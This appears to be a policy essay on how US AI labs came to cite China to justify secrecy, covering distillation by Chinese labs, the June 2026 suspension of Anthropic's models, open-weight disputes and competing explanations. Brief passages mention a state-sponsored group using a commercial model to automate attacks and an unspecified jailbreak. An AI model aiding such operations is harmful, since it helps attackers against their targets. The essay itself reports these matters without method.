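Chinese developers did nearly all of their catching up by January 2025, while the agencies date the distillation campaigns from "at least late 2024". The US lead then grew during 2025, when the agencies say the copying was well under way. Chinese developers may have copied GPT-4 earlier without anyone noticing, and the lead might have grown more without distillation. But the timing in the chart doesn't seem to fit an industry that advances mainly by copying.

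The only figure for distillation's effect came from a lab. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, said in July that America was six to nine months ahead and could have been "a year to 18 months ahead" without distillation (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). On that estimate, distillation had halved America's lead. At the rate of progress Aschenbrenner assumed, the missing six to nine months are equivalent to having 1.8 to 2.4 times the computing power. That is a large loss, but it does not account for the whole difference between the countries. Chhabra did not show how he estimated what the lead would have been without distillation.

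Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, was more cautious. She told senators that there was strong evidence of copying by Chinese companies but that public information did not show how much it had helped them. Distillation can supply training data or let a developer skip some steps, she said, but it cannot reproduce a whole model. She thought it unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies kept up. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, agreed that ending distillation would slow Chinese progress but not stop it, and credited R1 mainly to reinforcement learning.

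Reuters has since gathered evidence that does not depend on the labs. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements, company disclosures and government documents, and found organisations using output from American models to train Chinese ones in increasingly sophisticated ways. An earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents found institutions linked to the Chinese military doing the same, according to SiliconANGLE's *Report claims China is distilling U.S. frontier models* (2026). These documents are good evidence that the practice is widespread, but like the request counts, they don't show how much it improved the best Chinese models.

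Limits on chips may well matter more than limits on distillation. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power.

Toner also warned in her testimony that worries about intellectual property "must not be used as an excuse" to withhold information about risks. She wanted labs to share the results of their safety tests, the goals they train models to pursue, why they think their precautions are sufficient, and how much of their research AI already does. Hardly any of this overlaps with the trade secrets a Chinese rival would want. Where it does, she suggested that labs tell the government or an outside auditor instead of the public.

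### Restricted models and the June 12 order

Misuse remained a reason for withholding models while the federal government was discussing distillation. In April, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because it was unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. Through Project Glasswing, companies could use it to find and repair flaws in their own systems before attackers had a comparable model.

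*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, compares this with OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 and notes that some people saw the Mythos release as a publicity stunt. The fear of misuse was better founded this time, because OpenAI had worried about what people might do with GPT-2's text, whereas by Anthropic's account a Chinese state-sponsored group had already used a commercially available model in late 2025 to automate most of an operation against about 30 targets. As in OpenAI's 2024 example of foreign hackers, a state was behind the misuse, so misuse is hard to distinguish from rivalry between states.

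The government soon wanted a say in who could use such models. On June 2 the White House issued an executive order that asked labs to let the government examine certain models before anyone else. Participation was voluntary, and the threshold for coverage was classified. Anthropic widened access to Mythos the same day.

On June 9 Anthropic launched Fable 5, a Mythos-class model for general use. Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, "including foreign national Anthropic employees". He cited technologies essential to national security. The government and Anthropic had also disagreed about a possible jailbreak that adversaries might exploit.

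An online service doesn't normally know its users' citizenship, and Anthropic shut off both models for everyone to avoid compliance problems. About 200 large firms, including JPMorgan, Apple and Amazon, lost Mythos overnight, according to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*. Many were presumably using it to repair their own software, so an order meant to keep adversaries from exploiting a flaw also took a defensive tool away from American companies.

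Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai had predicted in May that Washington would aim its export controls more directly at models and algorithms. Within weeks, Washington did so, applying the controls to an American company's models.

The dispute ended in negotiation. After a meeting at the G7 summit in France, President Trump said that Anthropic was no longer a national security threat, and the White House and the company began working on a way to judge how serious a model's flaws are. By July 16, less than five weeks after the order, Fable 5 was widely available again, and *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026) called it the most advanced widely available model.

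### Kimi K3 and the July dispute over open weights

Gordon was writing about the release of Kimi K3, an open-weight model that Moonshot said was competitive with Fable 5. On July 21, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to sanction Chinese labs that had built their models on theft. He said the government was finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones. The next day, Kratsios accused Moonshot of copying Fable.

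A watermark, a hidden pattern in a model's output, could give outsiders the kind of evidence they had lacked since January 2025. Anyone can download an open-weight model and look for the pattern if someone publishes how to detect it. But copiers would then also learn how to remove it, so the people with the best evidence have a reason to keep it secret.

The dates limit what Moonshot could have taken from Fable. Only 37 days passed between Fable's launch and K3's release, and for part of that time nobody outside Anthropic could use Fable. Moonshot could have added Fable's answers in the last stages of training, but it must have built most of K3 before Fable launched. China's Commerce Ministry pointed to such short intervals in its July reply. Moonshot could still have copied earlier Claude models over a longer period, as Anthropic had said in February and the agencies repeated in September.

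Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that American officials defended open models and called legitimate distillation vital to innovation while accusing Moonshot of theft. OpenAI and Anthropic meanwhile warned policymakers about powerful open-weight models. David Sacks, by then an adviser to the administration, said the scrutiny the companies wanted could amount to regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect the largest companies from competitors in the name of safety.

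In his reply, Dario Amodei cited the risk of misuse and argued, as OpenAI had in its 2024 comment to the government, that a developer loses control of a model once its weights are released. He said he had "never advocated" a ban on open-weight models, according to *Closed-model protection call due to anxiety of competition* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily that accuses him of protecting a closed business model.

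OpenAI took a milder position. Its spokesperson told Axios that "advances in Chinese open-weight models are not an argument against openness" and called for a national framework to evaluate new models quickly. The article's title, *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (Axios), is stronger than the spokesperson's statement. OpenAI had its own open model to defend, and it did not explain how the framework would treat other developers' open models.

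Sacks was right that closed labs stand to gain from tighter rules on open models. That doesn't rebut Amodei, because released weights can't be recalled, whether or not Anthropic benefits from making that argument. The better test of Sacks's charge is whether a proposed rule would also burden the lab that supports it. Anthropic had backed a Massachusetts bill that required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months and public reports on the results. OpenAI endorsed a version without those requirements. Large companies can afford such tests more easily than small ones, so the bill could still have favoured Anthropic, but it would also have made Anthropic disclose more.

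Researchers worried instead about losing access to Chinese models. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on technology, told Axios that this would be a "big problem for doing research". Chinese models had become so useful to American scientists partly because of American labs' own secrecy.

### Who decides on access

The labs had asked the government for help against Chinese copying and espionage, but they had less control over what else it might do in the name of national security. When Anthropic barred Chinese-controlled companies in September 2025, it chose majority ownership as the test and accepted the lost revenue. The Commerce Department's test in June 2026 was the citizenship of every user, and it applied to citizens of Canada and France as much as to those of China.

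RUSI argues that the lack of shared standards makes this worse because each lab has to bargain with the government alone. Anthropic was in a poor position to bargain. It had quarrelled with the Pentagon over the use of its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and had gone to court after the government designated it a "supply chain risk". It is hard for a lab to refuse the government a voluntary preview of new models when the government has just shown that it can shut one down.

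Foreign customers also learned that they could lose access to a model overnight. RUSI expects more countries to build their own systems or rely on open-weight ones, many of them Chinese. If they do, an order intended to protect the American lead could push customers toward the companies that the US government was accusing of theft.

The rule on employees may harm a lab the most. In October 2025 OpenAI had asked for looser export rules for its vetted foreign staff, but the June order tightened them. A British engineer in San Francisco who had helped build Fable 5 could no longer use it, even to investigate the jailbreak that had worried the government.

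## Why the language changed: four explanations

By 2025 the labs spoke of China far more than they had in 2023, but they were withholding their training methods and data before the language changed. An explanation for the new language may therefore not explain the secrecy. There are four main explanations. China may have become a bigger threat, as its labs caught up and American secrets became more valuable to thieves. The labs may have been addressing a new audience, an administration that valued dominance over safety. They may have wanted a more respectable reason for secrecy that served their commercial interests. Or secrecy may have protected them from copyright and liability claims, whatever reasons they gave in public.

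| Explanation | When the language or secrecy should change | How companies should differ |
|---|---|---|
| Greater threat | After Chinese advances or thefts | Little, since all of them face the same rivals |
| New audience | When a new government takes office, or when a company turns to different listeners | Little in front of the same officials |
| Commercial interest | When the government is deciding something a company cares about | By what each company sells |
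| Legal protection | After lawsuits and court rulings | By how risky each company's training data is |

### A closer rival and costlier theft

Chinese labs did largely catch up. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months.

Theft also became more costly. A stolen method that cut training costs by a tenth would have saved about $8 million on GPT-4, but $100 million on a billion-dollar training run of the kind Dario Amodei described in March 2025. So a lab could reasonably worry more about spies in 2025 even if the number of spies had not grown.

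The known thefts don't explain the change in language well. In April 2023, OpenAI's executives told staff about that year's breach, and two months later Sam Altman invited Chinese researchers to help make AI safe. The executives believed the hacker had acted alone, so the breach may not have affected their view of China. In her Senate testimony of April 2026, Toner said hackers had just taken four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American labs. Much of that data could probably help someone train an advanced model. Labs can evidently lose secrets through their suppliers, but Toner did not link this theft to China.

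Altman was already describing China as an opponent in July 2024, six months before DeepSeek released R1. An earlier Chinese advance might have influenced him. The Chinese company Zhipu released GLM-4 in early 2024, and The Wire China describes that model as matching the best Western ones.

OpenAI then referred to China less often in its October 2025 letter to the White House than in its March letter. The American lead on SCSP's chart grew over roughly the same period, so someone could argue that OpenAI's language rose and fell with the threat. But a wider lead doesn't explain why the October letter no longer mentioned espionage but still mentioned Chinese power stations.

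Differences between companies are a bigger problem for this explanation. All the American labs faced the same Chinese rivals, yet Meta cited them to defend open models, and OpenAI did the same when it released gpt-oss. A growing threat can explain why everyone began to mention China, but what each company wanted to publish also depended on whether it thought secrecy would work, and Mark Zuckerberg thought it wouldn't.

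Labs' attitudes to compulsory security are another test of whether they mainly feared theft. At a House hearing in May 2025, Nick Andersen, a former government cybersecurity official, complained that the United States set no minimum security standards for companies building new models, according to the House transcript. A lab that mainly feared theft should welcome such standards, because they would stop its rivals from saving time by neglecting security. Anthropic fits this description better than OpenAI. It asked for federal security standards in March 2025 and later supported a legal duty to protect model weights, while OpenAI mostly asked for intelligence, clearances and protection for what it told the government.

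### What officials wanted to hear

The Trump administration can't have started the change. Altman's article about authoritarian AI and Amodei's proposal for a coalition of democracies both came out in 2024, under President Biden. Biden's officials were already preoccupied with China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes Axios reporters who wrote in January 2025 that every background conversation with his senior team came back to it.

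Paul Triolo, who writes about technology and China, argues in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that policy circles made the same shift even earlier. Around 2021 and 2022, he says, their concern about anyone misusing AI became concern about China in particular. The first sweeping controls on chip exports followed in October 2022. If he is right, the labs were publicly adopting a view that much of Washington already held.

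The audience explanation works better if the labs adapted their language to whoever was listening, regardless of who was president. In 2017, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Altman warned US intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". Six years later Altman praised Chinese researchers to an audience in Beijing, a change that a steadily growing threat would not explain.

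Chris Lehane also changed his tone. He had signed OpenAI's March 2025 letter, which described the Chinese Communist Party as determined to overtake America. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* reports that in 2026 he suggested using the American lead to build a global system for safer AI that might include China. He cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model, as Altman did in the Senate in 2023. The two governments had considered a dialogue on advanced AI at their May 2026 summit in Beijing, so officials had become more receptive to such ideas. But Claude Mythos Preview had also shown how good models were becoming at finding software flaws, which gave Lehane another reason to want international rules.

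Amodei has changed his position too. In 2017 he warned that an AI race between the United States and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen", and Triolo contrasts this with his later support for winning one. Amodei may simply have changed his mind in eight years. He has not told the Trump administration only what it wanted to hear. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and David Sacks thought it better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than on Chinese ones. Anthropic still kept predicting very powerful AI and asking for tighter chip controls, though it did change its language, presenting misuse as a threat to national security.

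The best evidence for the audience explanation comes from comparing what Anthropic told two audiences in the same year. It wrote to the White House about foreign adversaries but gave Stanford's transparency researchers commercial reasons for withholding various facts. The comparison is imperfect because the White House had asked what the government should do, while the researchers had asked about disclosure. But if China had been Anthropic's main reason for keeping those facts private, the company could have told the researchers so.

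### What each company stood to gain

If commercial interest explains the language, companies should use the rivalry with China to support whatever they already wanted to sell, and they largely do. Nvidia, which sells chips, called export controls "misguided" and argued that America wins by sharing its technology with the world, according to Transformer. Anthropic, which buys computing power and sells access to models, used the same rivalry to argue for stricter controls. Scale AI, which won a $249 million defence contract in 2022, and Palantir, another military supplier, cited China when asking for a larger Pentagon AI budget.

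Zuckerberg was using the argument long before the current models existed. In 2018, after the firm Cambridge Analytica harvested data from millions of Facebook users, he told senators that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would leave America behind its Chinese competitors. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes his August 2026 essay defending open-source AI, in which he still cited competition with China but now wanted "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

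Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer it was an open secret in Washington that one could "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Companies have cited China in support of a wide range of policies, which suggests she is right. This is weaker evidence about whether any particular executive is sincere, because people may choose a business model for the same reasons that they favour a policy.

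The commercial explanation is also hard to refute, because almost any position benefits some company. A fair test needs a case where a company's stated concern about China cost it money. Anthropic's refusal to serve Chinese-owned companies is such a case, although it also made distillation harder for competitors.

The idea that labs needed a more respectable reason for secrecy is weaker, because they were willing to admit the commercial one. OpenAI mentioned competition before safety when it withheld GPT-4's design, and Ilya Sutskever ranked the two in the same order. Anthropic gave the transparency researchers its commercial explanation for 27 separate questions, which a company embarrassed by that explanation would be unlikely to do.

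A lab needs a patriotic justification mainly when it wants the government to act, since it can withhold a paper without anyone's permission. Officials are unlikely to restrict chip sales, override state laws or pay for power lines to raise OpenAI's profits, but they may do so to beat China. This would explain why the labs talked about China much more when discussing policy than when discussing disclosure.

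### Silence and the courts

Fear of copyright lawsuits can explain only part of the labs' secrecy. It would give a company reason to hide the books, websites and pirated collections it had trained on, but much less reason to hide a model's size or the computing power used to train it, and labs hide those too.

The timing is ambiguous evidence that legal risk motivated the secrecy. The makers of image generators already faced copyright lawsuits when OpenAI withheld GPT-4's training data. But OpenAI had withheld GPT-2's dataset in 2019, before those lawsuits, and had cited misuse. None of the main labs appears to have publicly given legal risk as a reason for secrecy, but this is weak evidence against the explanation, because such an admission would help a company's opponents in court.

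Secrecy protects a company only partly, because a court can make it show its data to the other side. Christopher Mohr, who represented the trade association SIIA at the House hearing, said judges usually protect trade secrets with an order limiting who may see them. Secrecy therefore helps a company most before anyone sues, when authors don't know whether it used their work. Once a lawsuit begins, such an order can keep what one plaintiff learns from reaching others.

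OpenAI did cite competition with China in the copyright dispute, but to argue for the right to train on copyrighted text. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives this as an example of a company using the AI race to resist regulation. If OpenAI gets a secure legal right to use such text, it will have less to fear from naming its sources. If it still refuses, commercial secrecy will look like the better explanation.

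### When something becomes a security matter

Securitization theory describes what happens when people in authority start treating a subject as a matter of security. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and other scholars associated with Copenhagen developed it in the 1990s. A speaker tells an audience that something threatens the survival of what they value, such as their country. If the audience accepts this claim, it may allow measures it would normally reject, such as secret decisions, emergency powers or the suspension of ordinary rules. The scholars call the claim alone a "securitizing move", which succeeds only if the audience accepts it.

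The theory can apply even when the threat is real. A government can respond to a real spy by removing a subject from public debate or by passing an ordinary law after open hearings.

AI labs' secrecy was securitized only if labs or officials described China as a threat to national survival, the relevant audience agreed, and that audience therefore excused labs from disclosure they would otherwise have owed. There is plenty of evidence for the first two conditions. Lawfare quotes the Republican senator Ted Cruz on the need to outrace China without burdening American developers with European-style rules. It also quotes the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer, who warned that a country that fell behind in AI would "fall behind everywhere".

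There is much less evidence that anyone excused labs from disclosure. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which supporters defended as necessary to beat China, but Congress never enacted it. California then passed its disclosure law, which requires companies to justify any redaction they make on national security grounds. Both outcomes suggest that lawmakers took the Chinese threat seriously and still wanted to debate the rules. In October 2025 OpenAI requested an exemption from public records law, which would have been better evidence if the company had used China to argue for it.

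The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models fits the theory better. The government cited national security without publishing its evidence, and ordinary customers lost access overnight. But in this case the state overruled a lab. The Cairo Review's article on nationalization argues that a lab that considers a model too dangerous for general release "has already conceded the central premise behind state control". A company that invites the government to see its work as a security matter can't be sure it will keep making the decisions.

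### The critics of the race story

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk and governance at the University of Cambridge, argues in "The Most Dangerous Fiction" that the story of a US–China race for global dominance through AI "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction". Amadori and colleagues quote the passage at length. He reasons that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that the stronger versions of the story come almost entirely from the West. He thinks the story is increasingly used to justify progress at all costs, including policies that favour AI companies over other people.

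Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke expanded on this argument in The Wire China, writing that the race to AGI is between American companies, "with the spectre of Chinese AGI used as justification". They said China's leaders have not made AGI a national priority and care more about spreading AI through the economy. According to Transformer, China's main plan for doing this, the AI+ Initiative, never mentions AGI or superintelligence. The Transformer article draws on a paper Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, so it isn't independent support, but anyone can check the plan itself.

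His argument doesn't settle the question of secrecy, because a Chinese company can steal an American method whether or not its government wants AGI. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want it, as Transformer acknowledges, though their companies have far less money than their American rivals. Secrets may therefore be leaking to Chinese companies even if the race between governments is largely a fiction. Ó hÉigeartaigh also finds it plausible that a leading country could one day make its advantage permanent, which is the fear behind much of the race story.

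In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri argues that abandoning safety rules would not deliver the security its supporters promise. He calls this bargain the "Regulation Sacrifice." To illustrate the thinking behind it, he quotes OpenAI's warning about the Chinese Communist Party and Google's description of a global competition that policy decisions will settle, both from the companies' 2025 letters. He rejects the assumptions that a country can keep a technological lead, that rules slow innovation much, and that racing without rules makes the country safer. On the first, he argues that a lead that disappears within months is not worth a permanent loss of safety.

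Abiri counts disclosure requirements among the protections that deregulation would remove, which connects his argument to secrecy. But advocates of more secrecy at the labs could also cite his figures for the shrinking gap. Better protection would make the American lead last longer if Chinese companies are catching up by taking American methods, but it would make little difference if they are catching up through their own research. The gap alone doesn't show which is happening. His criticism also applies better to OpenAI, which wanted relief from state laws, than to Anthropic, which asked the government to test models and to encourage companies to share more about their work.

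*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) is about military uses of AI and who decides how much danger is acceptable. It takes its standard from Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found the study of technological risk. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life. He thought that in a democracy, experts should measure risks and the public and its representatives should decide which ones to accept.

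Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies have taken over that decision. In what they call "safety revisionism", companies and AI safety organisations loosen the meanings of established engineering terms and use a supposed arms race to justify lower standards. They are as sceptical of speculative warnings about human extinction as of the arms race. In their view, companies were claiming the right to judge the danger in both 2023 and 2025, so the labs did not replace a good reason with a bad one.

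Outsiders can compare Starr's numerical limit with accident records. Anthropic's third safety level depends on whether a model could "significantly" help someone make a weapon, which outsiders can judge only if they see the tests. This makes secrecy about test results more serious than secrecy about a model's size. But Khlaaf and Myers West say little about what labs publish, so their paper is better evidence about who sets safety standards than about why the labs' language changed.

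Triolo links the race to secrecy more directly. In 2025 he warned that the American government and leading labs were moving toward closed development, in which the public would not get the most advanced systems and even allied governments would struggle to tell how close anyone was to AGI. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos a year later resembles his prediction, but Anthropic's reason was what hackers might do with the model.

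### Toner's answer

Some people who take Chinese theft seriously reject the critics' view of China entirely. Yusuf Mahmood told the House Select Committee on the CCP that China was about seven months behind and that its companies' successes increasingly had to be seen in light of a state-backed campaign of theft. CSIS's *Protecting Our Edge*, testimony for the May 2025 hearing, argues that authoritarian governments exploit the free circulation of ideas to acquire American secrets. This could be a reason to publish less, but it also calls free circulation a strength of open societies.

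At the same hearing, Toner agreed that the threat was real but not that it justified general secrecy. In written testimony published by CSET, her research centre, she told the committee that the government had a critical national-security interest in protecting the labs' trade secrets and an equally critical interest in understanding what the labs were building. She wanted Congress to pursue both, arguing, as she would again in 2026, that the labs' trade secrets hardly overlap with the facts the public needs.

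When a congressman asked whether fear of losing to China was a good argument against regulation, she said no. She said that rules dictating how to build a model could slow companies down, but disclosure rules only require companies to share information about what they are doing.

John Villasenor, a professor who testified beside her, was less sure that the two kinds of information were so separate. He said many transparency requirements would touch on trade secrets, though lawmakers could generally write rules that avoided them. He also credited America's lead partly to letting companies choose what to reveal. For such overlaps, Toner again suggested disclosing the information to the government or an outside auditor instead of the public.

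In 2026 she added that sensitive information is already at risk inside the labs, so the relevant question is how much a second copy adds. Suppose spies have a probability p of stealing a secret from the lab and, independently, a probability q of stealing it from a government system. The chance that they get it from at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)

If p is 50% and q is 5%, sharing raises the risk from 50% to 52.5%. If the lab improves its security until p is also 5%, sharing raises the risk from 5% to almost 10%. Her argument therefore weakens as labs get the security she wants them to have. It also applies only to secrets. Publishing a test result that would be of no use to a Chinese developer does not add to this risk.

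Toner's testimony weakens the case for using China to justify broad secrecy, even if the critics underrate China. She sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, when the company withheld GPT-4's design, but her testimony was about what companies should disclose and doesn't explain why OpenAI withheld it.

### Evidence that could separate the explanations

All four explanations can be true together, because they can apply to different decisions. A lab might hide a training method from competitors, hide its list of training books from authors, strengthen its security against Chinese spies, and mention only the spies in a letter to the White House. The explanations conflict only when someone claims that one of them was the main reason for a particular decision.

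A lab that feared only China would have little reason to keep a training method from a well-guarded American rival. Toner told the Senate that American labs share some information about distillation attacks, although company lawyers reportedly limit this for fear of breaking antitrust law. The labs aren't known to share their best training methods, which suggests that competition is part of the reason they keep them secret. But a lab could also reasonably worry that sharing a secret with more companies would make a leak more likely.

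Internal records would be much better evidence. The most useful would be the decisions of the committees that review research papers, from before and after January 2025. If reviewers began to cite Chinese labs as a reason to reject papers they would previously have approved, the threat changed what the company published. If they kept citing OpenAI or Google as the reason, the threat probably changed only how the company talked. Early drafts of the policy submissions would show whether the references to China came from security staff or from lobbyists. Legal advice about training data would show how much the fear of lawsuits mattered.

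Companies rarely release such records voluntarily. The public learned through a lawsuit that OpenAI had private doubts about openness in 2016, and another lawsuit may reveal more. Employees could also come forward, but existing whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report illegal acts, and giving a misleading reason for secrecy is usually legal. Toner asked the Senate to pass a bill that would protect AI workers who report risks to public safety, but it might not cover someone who knew only that a company had cited China as its reason for secrecy when the real reason was its competitors.
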